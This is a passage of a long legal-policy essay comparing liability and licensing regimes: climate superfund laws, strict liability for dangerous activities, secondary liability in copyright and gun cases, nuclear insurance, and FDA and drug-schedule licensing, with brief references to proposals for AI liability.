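The Supreme Court may not resolve these questions. It also asked whether it had jurisdiction yet, since Colorado's courts have issued no final judgment, and both liberal and conservative justices pursued the point. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, told Drugmand that a dismissal or a 4–4 split was plausible. Either would let Boulder continue its case in state court. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026 and may not do so until spring 2027. State courts disagree about such cases. Maryland's highest court affirmed the dismissal of similar suits by local governments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Moore*.

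### Climate superfund laws

Two states have passed laws to avoid having to prove wrongdoing. Vermont passed the first in 2024, after severe floods the previous summer. Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the state modelled its law on the federal superfund, which taxed oil and chemical companies to clean up toxic waste sites. Vermont would spend the money it collects on drains, sewage works and roads built for worse weather.

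New York followed in December 2024 with a much larger law. It would collect $75 billion over 25 years from fossil fuel producers and refiners, based on emissions between 2000 and 2024 (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*). Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the emissions the law counts, so a company with 2% would owe $1.5 billion, or $60 million a year.

These laws come nearer to categorical liability than anything imposed on the tobacco industry. A company is liable if it sold enough of the product, and the state does not have to show that it lied, was careless, or that anyone could have made a cleaner petrol. Bloomberg Law's *Vermont Superfund Law Reaches Way Past Authority, Judge Told* (2025) quotes a US Justice Department filing that objects to Vermont's law on these grounds, calling it "retroactive strict liability". The objection to retroactivity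 has some force, because the sales were legal at the time and charging companies now cannot reduce past sales. Supporters can reply that flood damage also comes after the sales and that somebody has to pay for it. The laws do at least address the worry about juries, because an elected legislature decided which industry should pay.

State climate superfund laws have fared poorly in federal court. On 31 August 2026 Judge Brenda Sannes struck down New York's law in a case brought by 22 state attorneys general and several industry groups. She held that the federal Clean Air Act preempts the law and that its demands on foreign producers would intrude on foreign policy, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026). Earlier that year the EPA had withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, but Sannes ruled that this made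 no difference because preemption depends on the system Congress enacted, not on how the agency uses it. Under her reading, federal law can stop states from charging for emissions even while the federal government declines to control them. A second federal judge, Kevin Castel, also held the law invalid on 23 September, in a case brought by the federal government.

Judge Mary Kay Lanthier heard arguments over Vermont's climate law on 30 March 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Vermont's first-in-nation climate law faces legal challenge*), and no ruling had appeared by early December. Appeals from Vermont's federal court go to the same appeals court as those from New York's. In 2021 that court threw out New York City's climate suit against oil companies, which is not encouraging for Vermont.

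Winters (2026), in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, spoke to seven lawmakers from five other states. They thought the New York rulings had limited relevance to their own states, and most still wanted superfund laws. *Suncor* is a greater threat to their plans than those rulings. Pat Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law School, told Winters that in the worst case the Supreme Court would throw out consumer-protection and racketeering claims against oil companies along with the superfund laws. Cities and states would then also lose the deception arguments that worked against tobacco companies.

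## Liability for dangerous activities and for misuse by others

Plaintiffs in the tobacco and oil cases had to show that something was wrong with a product or with the seller's conduct. Two other bodies of law deal with dangers that come from an activity itself or from other people's misuse of a product. Under the first, a contractor who blasts rock beside a town must pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if he worked carefully and the dynamite was not defective. Under the second, courts ordinarily blame the person who commits a wrong with a lawful product, and the victim needs a particular reason to make the manufacturer pay as well.

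### From a flooded mine to section 520

The law on dangerous activities goes back to a case about a reservoir in Lancashire. The mill owner John Rylands had hired contractors to build it. The water broke into the shaft of an abandoned coal mine, ran along the old passages and flooded a neighbouring mine that Thomas Fletcher was working. Rylands had not known about the old workings, and an arbitrator found that he had not been negligent. The contractors probably had been negligent, but according to Boston, in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity*, the privity rule presumably kept Fletcher from suing them.

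In 1866 Justice Blackburn decided for Fletcher anyway. He held that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He thought he was stating settled law, and his other examples were cattle that eat a neighbour's corn, a privy that leaks into a cellar, and fumes from an alkali works. The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but Lord Cairns confined the rule to a "non-natural" use of land. Later English judges took him to mean a use that was unusual for the place.

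American courts were slow to follow *Rylands v. Fletcher*. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s, apparently because their judges thought it would make a landowner pay whenever anything escaped. By the 1930s nearly half of American jurisdictions had accepted some version of it. The first Restatement, in 1938, imposed strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, which it defined as those that carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate and that were not a matter of common usage.

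William Prosser, who also drafted the rule on defective products, replaced this definition in the second Restatement. Section 520, published in its final form in 1977, tells judges to consider six factors in deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm;
- how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
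- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Judges weigh the factors together, and in theory none is indispensable. The third Restatement, in 2010, returned to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Value to the community is no longer part of the test, and location matters only because a crowded place can make the risk greater. Driving is not subject to strict liability under any version, although it kills a great many people and no amount of care makes it safe. The usual justification is that most people drive or benefit from driving, and so impose on others about the same risk they bear, which is not true of blasting.

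### The spill at Blue Island

In January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid filled a leased railway tank car in Louisiana with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a raw material for acrylic fibres, and sent it towards New Jersey. Acrylonitrile is flammable, poisonous and possibly carcinogenic. On 9 January the car was at Blue Island, just south of Chicago, in a yard belonging to the Indiana Harbor Belt, a small switching railway. Two workers saw liquid pouring from the car's bottom outlet. A fitting had snapped at an old weld, and its cap was dangling from a chain. They tried to put the cap back but couldn't, and safety rules forbade them to climb to the shut-off valve on top of the car while the track was in use. Once the car had reached a siding, workers found the valve open, with bolts missing, and stopped the leak with half a turn of the wheel.

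In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, the trial judge, Moran (1987), put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours. Illinois's environmental agency considered more than 10 parts per million in ground water highly unsafe, and the first readings under the yard were 8,000. The clean-up cost the railway $981,022.75, which it tried to recover from Cyanamid.

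Moran held Cyanamid strictly liable. The railway wanted him to define the activity as carrying acrylonitrile in a defective tank car, which would have made the case easy. He refused, because under Illinois law an activity has to be dangerous "in its normal or nondefective state". The location was decisive for him, because a spill of this chemical beside a residential suburb does far more harm than one in open country, and derailments happen despite the best of care. He also found that the activity was not common. Cyanamid pointed out that companies shipped millions of gallons safely every year, but Moran judged how common an activity is by how many people do it rather than how often, and very few people ship acrylonitrile by the tank car.

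The appeals court reversed him. Posner (1990), who wrote the opinion and was a founder of the economic analysis of law, explained the six factors using an 1822 New York case. The court had made a balloonist pay for vegetables that a crowd trampled when he came down in a city garden. Nobody at the time could steer a balloon to a chosen spot, so he had not been careless. But he could have flown somewhere else, or not flown at all. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) quotes the general argument Posner drew from the case. He argued that negligence is the normal rule and works well when people can prevent accidents by being careful. Where care is futile, strict liability gives them a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

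A simple calculation shows the difference. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula, a person is negligent if he omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a badly maintained tank car has one chance in 1,000 of causing a $1 million spill, and a $200 repair lowers that to one in 10,000. The repair prevents $900 of expected damage, so a shipper who omits it is negligent. Once he has made it, $100 of expected damage remains on every trip. Under negligence law he pays none of that, so he has no reason to choose a safer route that costs $50 more. Under strict liability he bears the whole $100, so he takes the safer route if it prevents more than $50 of expected damage. In principle a court could call the choice of route careless too, but courts mostly examine how someone carried out an activity and seldom ask whether he should have done less of it.

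Posner accepted this reasoning but found that it did not help the railway. Somebody had been careless with the valve, and the danger of a spill from a carefully maintained car was "negligible", so negligence law could deal with the problem. He also doubted that the chemicals could be routed around cities. The hubs of the American railway network are in cities, and a detour may be longer and use worse track, which could make an accident more likely. He suggested that the houses, rather than the chemicals, might be in the wrong place, and compared them to a home built between the runways at O'Hare airport.

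Posner's best-known remark in the case is that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". If it were a property of acrylonitrile itself, Cyanamid might be liable whenever a railway spilled its product. But the railway argued only that moving acrylonitrile through a city was abnormally dangerous, not that making it was, and Cyanamid was the shipper, not the carrier. Cardozo and Atkin had made roughly the same move for products when they stopped asking whether a thing was dangerous in itself. Posner sent the case back so that the railway could pursue its negligence claim.

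Critics say the doctrine almost never applies under this reading. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) argues that the opinion taught judges that strict liability should rarely displace negligence, even for businesses that impose high risks on outsiders. The trend was wider than one opinion. In 1999, after reviewing about a hundred decisions, Boston reported that plaintiffs rarely won and that the doctrine was close to extinction. Judges recited all six factors and then dismissed the case on the third, because reasonable care could have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Section 520 refers to eliminating the risk, which is much harder than reducing it. Judges also described activities broadly. No amount of care makes a leaking petrol tank harmless, but care can considerably reduce the risk from "the placement of petroleum products in underground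 tanks", and judges usually chose the broader description. In effect, plaintiffs had to show that negligence could not be proved before strict liability would apply.

It is hard to prove that care could not have prevented an accident, because an investigator who looks for long enough will usually find a lapse. Recent proposals to class AI development as abnormally dangerous face the same obstacle. A rule that reserves strict liability for cases where care fails still covers blasting, and it may cover accidents that destroy the evidence. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), Washington's Supreme Court imposed strict liability after a petrol tanker exploded, and Posner distinguished that case on the ground that the explosion could have destroyed any proof of carelessness.

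Sykes thinks the result in Indiana Harbor was sensible but would have reached it on different grounds. The railway was part of the same chain of contracts as Cyanamid and engaged in the same activity, so a court could have held that it had accepted the risk. A Riverdale resident with a contaminated well would have been a much better plaintiff.

### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

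Nobody at Blue Island meant any harm. The law on manufacturers' liability for users who do mean harm is most developed in copyright. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because its customers were copying films from television. An appeals court had sided with the studios because it found that such copying was the machine's main use, or at least its most conspicuous one. The Supreme Court reversed. A customer could lawfully tape a programme to watch later, so the Betamax was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and selling it to the public did not make Sony responsible for infringement. This rule is very generous to manufacturers because it depends on what a product can do, rather than on what most people do with it.

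In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a product's lawful uses do not protect a company that takes active steps to encourage unlawful ones. Two companies gave away file-sharing software that had lawful uses but that people used to copy music and films on an enormous scale. The companies had advertised to people who had used earlier piracy services, had built no filters and earned more as use grew. The Court added that the failure to build filters would not have been enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

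The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider that knew its service was being used to infringe copyright but did not encourage it. Cox has about six million subscribers. In roughly two years, a firm that record companies had hired to trace piracy sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that somebody had used to infringe copyright. Cox sent warnings, suspended some accounts and could terminate a subscriber's service after thirteen notices. It said this had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified. The record companies replied that it had cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

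The Supreme Court decided for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that the provider of a service is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use, and internet access has many. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard under which knowledge and a material contribution were sufficient.

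Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out liability that *Grokster* left possible. Under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, she wrote, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, may be liable for the shooting even if he did not want it to happen. Cox did not know enough for a court to infer intent, because each notice identified only a connection, which might be used by a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password or a whole university. But the majority's rule would also protect a provider that sells a connection to a man who says his last provider cut him off for piracy. In 1998 Congress offered protection from liability to providers that terminate repeat infringers. Sotomayor's objection that providers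 now have little reason to earn that protection is hard to answer.

### Guns

Copyright law does not govern physical injuries, and negligence law can require a company to guard against crimes it should foresee. Lawsuits over guns have tested how far that duty extends. In 1981 a robber shot Olen Kelley, a Maryland grocery store worker, with a cheap short-barrelled revolver. Kelley sued the companies that made and sold it. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), Maryland's highest court found that none of the available doctrines applied. The revolver was not defective, because it fired when the robber pulled the trigger. Selling handguns was not an abnormally dangerous activity either, because in Maryland that doctrine concerned the use of land.

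The court then made a new rule for "Saturday Night Specials", small handguns that were cheap, easy to hide, badly made and inaccurate. It held makers and sellers of these guns strictly liable to innocent victims, reasoning that the guns are of little use for sport, police work or protecting a home, and that a manufacturer knows or ought to know that criminals will be the main users. This was close to categorical liability, but only for a small part of the market. It resembled the *Sony* rule in reverse, because liability rested on the gun's lack of substantial lawful uses. In 1988 the state legislature abolished the new liability and set up a board to decide which handguns dealers could sell, and voters upheld the law in a referendum. Few other courts had followed Maryland.

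Congress ended most of the argument in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which generally bars suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. A victim can still sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it. Victims can also sue over defective designs, but if the shooter committed a crime by a voluntary act, the law treats that act as the sole cause of the harm. This defeats most arguments that a gun used in a crime should have had a safer design. The most litigated exception applies when a company caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns.

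Mexico tried to use that exception. It has one gun shop and issues fewer than fifty gun permits a year, and its government says that up to 90% of the guns found at crime scenes there came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers for aiding and abetting illegal sales by American dealers to traffickers. It alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, imposed no controls on their distributors and dealers, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels. Colt, for example, sold a pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata on it.

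In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But she explained that an accomplice must take part in a crime and want to bring it about, and she illustrated this with two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that had sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this one was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after federal officials had warned it that doctors were breaking the law with its drugs. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court found social media companies not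 liable when they had failed to remove supporters of the terrorist group ISIS but had treated them like a billion other users.

Kagan compared the gun makers to Twitter. They sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico neither named the crooked dealers nor explained how a manufacturer two levels up would know who they were. The third complaint also failed. According to the official summary reproduced by FindLaw (2025), military-style rifles are widely legal and popular with ordinary buyers, and pistols with Mexican themes may appeal to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans". *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, who thought Mexico was really attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit".

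### When a maker answers for its users

These cases come from different fields, and the pharmacy's was a criminal prosecution, but the same considerations keep recurring.

| Defendant | Lawful uses | Encouraged the wrong? | Knew which customers? | Control after sale | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine pharmacy, 1943 | Large | Yes | Yes | Could refuse further orders | Yes |
| Betamax maker, 1984 | Large | No | No | None | No |
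| Maryland gun maker, 1985 | Very small, in the court's view | Proof not required | No | None | Yes, until the 1988 law |
| File-sharing companies, 2005 | Some | Yes | Mostly not | Little | Yes |
| Social media companies, 2023 | Very large | No | In part | Could close accounts | No |
| Gun makers, 2025 | Large | Not plausibly shown | No | None over the guns; some over distributors | No |
| Cox, 2026 | Very large | No | Connections, not people | Could cut off access | No |

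A company is usually safe from liability for others' misuse of its product unless it set out to promote that misuse, in which case the product's good uses don't protect it. Tailoring a product to a harmful use largely substitutes for direct proof of intent, because the seller of something useful only for breaking the law can hardly claim another purpose. Maryland went further and did not require intent.

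A company's knowledge of misuse counts toward liability when the company knows who the particular wrongdoers are. The pharmacy knew its doctor by name, whereas the gun makers knew only that some dealers were crooked. Makers of kitchen knives likewise know that some people will use them to kill, and if such general knowledge were enough, almost every business could be liable. But the rule has the awkward effect of putting a company that never investigates who misuses its product in a safer legal position than one that does.

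Control after sale has mattered less than one might expect. The gun maker and Cox both won, even though Cox could have disconnected a subscriber in minutes and a gun maker cannot take back a pistol. Control matters more in vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that applies when a company can supervise the wrongdoer and profits directly from the wrong. The jury also found Cox vicariously liable, but the appeals court overturned that finding because Cox earned nothing extra from piracy, though a service that charged by the song might have lost.

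### Nuclear power

Congress passed a law on who pays for nuclear accidents instead of waiting for courts to decide. A reactor can generate electricity for decades without hurting anybody, so its harm is incidental. But the hazard is so large that in the 1950s electricity companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set that limit, and Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently to the end of 2065.

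The Act puts liability on reactor owners and pays claims from two layers of insurance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. Each site must carry the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, whoever had the accident, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer comes to roughly $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge would bring the total for both layers to $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

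In return, the owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Somebody living near the plant would not have to prove that a valve was badly maintained, whereas the railway at Blue Island might have to. The bargain gives victims the main advantage of strict liability and a fund to pay them, and it removes the unlimited exposure that strict liability would otherwise bring. The shared second layer also gives every operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety, which is one reason nuclear operators inspect one another.

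The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and their adjusters advanced money for living expenses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the adjusters asked families to return any unspent money, and families sent back several thousand dollars. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, well within the first layer of insurance, and no American accident has reached the second layer.

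Critics call the cap a subsidy, and they seem to be right. An owner does not have to insure against damage above the cap, so the price of the electricity does not include that risk. Those who want cigarettes to carry their full cost argue for the opposite. Supporters answer that without the Act a large accident would bankrupt the owner and leave victims with little money after years of litigation. That is also true, but it supports compulsory insurance and a common fund more than it supports a cap.

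The sums may also be too small. Damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count as a separate incident. The money would also arrive slowly, because the Act protects the owners' finances by limiting their payments into the second layer to $24.7 million per reactor per year. Collecting even the $16.3 billion for a single incident would take more than six years.

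## Licensing by weighing benefit against harm: medicines, tobacco and chemicals

Licensing applies before a product is first sold, whereas damages and insurance pay out only after an injury. Lawmakers have developed licensing furthest for medicines. A regulator who approves a medicine usually expects it to harm some patients and must find that its benefits justify that harm. This method is hard to apply to a product with no medical benefit.

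### Two disasters

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug already sold as tablets. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavour. The company checked the mixture's taste, look and smell but did not test whether it was poisonous, and no law required such a test. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the label was false. An "elixir" had to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act.

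Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Requiring only evidence of safety suited the disaster that had prompted the law, because the elixir's harm was incidental. Sulfanilamide worked without the solvent, and a simple toxicity test would have shown that the solvent was poisonous.

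With thalidomide, the harm came from the drug itself. The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Taken early in pregnancy, it can stop a baby's limbs from forming properly, and it deformed more than 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application to sell it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review clock each time. The drug was still unapproved when news of the birth defects arrived from Germany in late 1961, but the applicant had already given samples to more than a thousand American doctors.

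The amendments that Congress passed in 1962 required "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug has the effects claimed on its label. They also required the FDA to make a decision on each drug, where previously its silence had counted as approval. Congress was responding to thalidomide, although that drug was an effective sedative and Kelsey had stopped it under the old safety rule. The effectiveness requirement was still justified, because nearly every drug carries some risk, and a patient who takes a useless one bears that risk for no benefit. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products that it had let onto the market since 1938, it found about a thousand ineffective.

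The two requirements have since become hard to separate. In drug law "safe" means that the expected benefit justifies the risk, so a reviewer cannot settle whether a drug is safe without knowing what it is for. For example, the FDA approved thalidomide, chemically unchanged, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a cancer of the bone marrow, with compulsory pregnancy tests and contraception for women who might conceive. An approval therefore covers a drug for a stated use, which is awkward for proposals to approve general-purpose AI models in the same way. Drug approval strikes much the same balance as comment k does for the rabies vaccine, but before the sale instead of after an injury.

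### Cigarettes as a medical device

In 1996 the FDA tried to bring cigarettes into this system. The Act defines a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine calms and stimulates people, suppresses appetite and causes addiction, and the agency had documents showing that the companies designed cigarettes with these effects in mind. In one, from 1972, an industry scientist urged executives to think of the packet as a container for a day's supply of nicotine. The FDA therefore classed nicotine as a drug and the cigarette as a device for delivering it. Its rules were mild, and they banned sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the identification of customers under 27, and limited most print advertising to black text on white.

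The tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck the rules down by five votes to four. The majority opinion by O'Connor (2000), in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, contains an argument that can be set out in five steps:

1. The FDA may leave a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, meaning that the benefit to the user's health outweighs the risk.
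2. By the FDA's own findings, nobody can use cigarettes safely for any therapeutic purpose.
3. So if the Act covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them.
4. Congress has decided that cigarettes should stay on sale.
5. So the Act does not cover cigarettes.

The FDA had supplied the second step by reporting that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. For the third, O'Connor relied on two parts of the Act. A device is "misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell, if it is dangerous to health when used as the label suggests, and no instructions could make smoking safe. The FDA would also have to put cigarettes in its strictest class of devices, which need approval before sale, and it could never find the reasonable assurance of safety that approval requires. For the fourth step, she pointed to six laws on tobacco and health that Congress had passed since 1965. They covered matters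 such as warnings and advertising, and in each Congress assumed that sales would continue.

The FDA had anticipated this problem and argued that cigarettes were "safe" in the Act's special sense because banning them would be worse than leaving them on sale. Millions of addicted people would go into withdrawal at once, and a black market might sell them something more dangerous. O'Connor replied that the FDA was comparing two government policies, whereas the Act required it to judge the product itself. She also rejected a comparison with chemotherapy drugs, which are poisonous but do some cancer patients more good than harm.

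Justice Stephen Breyer disputed the third step in a dissent reprinted in LSU's annotated teaching edition of the case, *Reading a case closely*. He argued that the majority's reasoning could equally support the opposite conclusion: if the Act's definition covers cigarettes and the Act requires a ban, then the FDA must ban them. He thought neither conclusion was right, because the Act says the agency "may" ban a dangerous device, not that it must. He gave the example of a mildly addictive sleeping pill that turns out to be harmful. If a sudden ban would drive users to something worse on the black market, while a warning would wean them off the pill, a law that forced the FDA to ban it would be perverse. He also supposed that unregulated smoking kills 4 in every 1,000 people, regulated smoking kills 1, and a ban kills 2 because of the black market. Regulation then gives each smoker the lowest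 risk, so the majority's contrast between individual and public safety disappears.

Breyer's arithmetic is correct, and his position seems better as policy. His reading of "safe" is harder to accept, because it would let the FDA call a product safe on the ground that its users are too addicted to give it up. The LSU annotator adds that the FDA has phased out dangerous drugs gradually but has never kept one on sale for fear of a black market.

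The decision left the deadliest consumer product outside the FDA's jurisdiction because it was so deadly. Each finding the FDA made against cigarettes strengthened the companies' case that the Act would require a ban. Gilhooley (2002), in *Tobacco Unregulated*, partly blames David Kessler, who ran the agency, for caring more about winning jurisdiction than about any particular rule. She thinks he probably hoped to regulate adult smoking later. She argues that a claim limited to smoking by minors might have survived, because the companies could not then have warned of a total ban. That is possible, but O'Connor's argument depends on what the Act would require once it applied at all, and a narrower claim would still have had to overcome that argument.

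### The 2009 Act

Congress eventually wrote a separate standard in the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which requires the FDA to refuse a new tobacco product unless selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Perry, Wesneski and Chapla note in *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA's Denial of Applications to Market Flavored* that the agency considers risks and benefits "to the population as a whole". It must estimate how many smokers will switch to the product or quit, and how many people who don't use tobacco will start using it. Congress also barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero, so courts could no longer infer that regulation must lead to a ban.

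The new test is close to the comparison that O'Connor had said the old Act did not allow. Suppose a new e-cigarette persuades 1,000 smokers to switch, and each one's chance of dying from tobacco falls from 50% to 10%. That prevents 400 deaths. If 5,000 teenagers who would otherwise have used nothing also take it up, and each runs a 5% risk of dying from it, 250 of them die and the product still does more good than harm. If 10,000 teenagers take it up, 500 die and the product fails the test. The same product can pass or fail depending on who buys it, whereas a medicine's approval depends mainly on what it does to the patients who take it as directed.

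For years flavoured e-cigarettes failed this test because teenagers like them. The FDA rejected a very large number of applications for flavoured liquids, and some manufacturers complained that it had changed its evidence requirements during the process. A federal appeals court agreed and called the refusals arbitrary, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously found that the appeals court was wrong, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that it "should have come as no surprise" that applicants needed rigorous evidence that the benefits outweighed the risk to young people, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*.

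On 5 May 2026 the agency authorised four pods made by Glas, including the first two e-cigarettes it had allowed in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. The FDA (2026) said the deciding factor was a lock on the device. Buyers have to prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working when it is away from the phone, and the app makes random biometric checks. In the company's tests, most adults over 21 could set it up, while young people could not. If such a lock kept out nine in ten of the 10,000 teenagers in the example above, their deaths would fall from 500 to 50 and the product would pass easily. The lock reduces harm to the population by keeping young people from using the product, but it doesn't make the product safer to inhale.

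Since then the FDA has moved towards easier market entry. In the same month it published guidance that could let more unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches be sold, surprising senior officials in its own tobacco centre, according to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). In July it allowed 20 ZYN nicotine pouches to carry a claim of reduced risk, Weaver (2026) reported in *FDA authorizes 20 ZYN nicotine pouches to be marketed*. One health advocate quoted in CBS News' *As FDA approves new marketing for nicotine pouches, some doctors sound alarms* called pouches a "profound risk" for young people.

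Two subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria sued the FDA in September over its delays. The Act gives the agency 180 days to decide on an application, but Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a huge backlog and a deadline that the agency routinely misses. On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it might replace its review rule, citing the lawsuit, the pace of new products and a widespread illegal market, but said it would keep applying the public health standard. In *FDA Must Maintain Strong Scientific Review Process for New Tobacco Products* (2026), the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative calls on the agency to keep the review strict and go after illegal sellers instead.

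Reason's main complaint is fair. Cigarettes that were on sale in February 2007 never had to pass the test and almost certainly could not, while much less dangerous products wait years for a decision. A licensing system that begins late usually protects products already on sale. But the complaint supports faster decisions more than a weaker test, because the harm to teenagers that the test weighs is also real.

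### Drug schedules

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse and their medical use. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety even under a doctor's supervision. Schedule II drugs also have a high potential for abuse, but doctors use them. Fentanyl is far stronger than heroin, but it is in Schedule II because hospitals need it for anaesthesia and severe pain. Schedules III to V hold medicines with progressively less potential for abuse. Tobacco looks like a candidate for Schedule I by these criteria, because it is highly addictive and has no medical use, but Congress excluded tobacco and alcohol from the Act by name.

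One chemical can be in two schedules at once. GHB, a sedative that criminals have used to drug victims, is in Schedule I, but the approved narcolepsy medicine made from it is in Schedule III. A drug usually leaves Schedule I when the FDA approves a product containing it, since approval proves a medical use. Otherwise the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can move it after the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does a scientific evaluation and opponents have a chance to demand a hearing. In practice the DEA seems to follow HHS's view. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DEA had agreed with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision (Hasse 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*).

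Marijuana has been the hardest case for the system. It has been in Schedule I since 1970, although most states now let patients use it. For decades the DEA accepted that a drug had a medical use only if the evidence was much like that required for a new medicine, including controlled trials. In 2023 HHS replaced that test with an easier one, which gives weight to widespread use by doctors under state programmes if some credible scientific evidence supports it. Opponents are still contesting the change, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*.

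In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved marijuana products, and those sold under a state medical licence, to Schedule III, so for now the schedule of a marijuana plant depends on the seller's licence. By the end of October the DEA had begun approving more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*, 2026). A wider proposal to reschedule marijuana went to a hearing before a DEA judge, who refused to reopen it for testimony about the auditors' report (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). His recommendation was still pending when the parties filed their final briefs in early November (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026).

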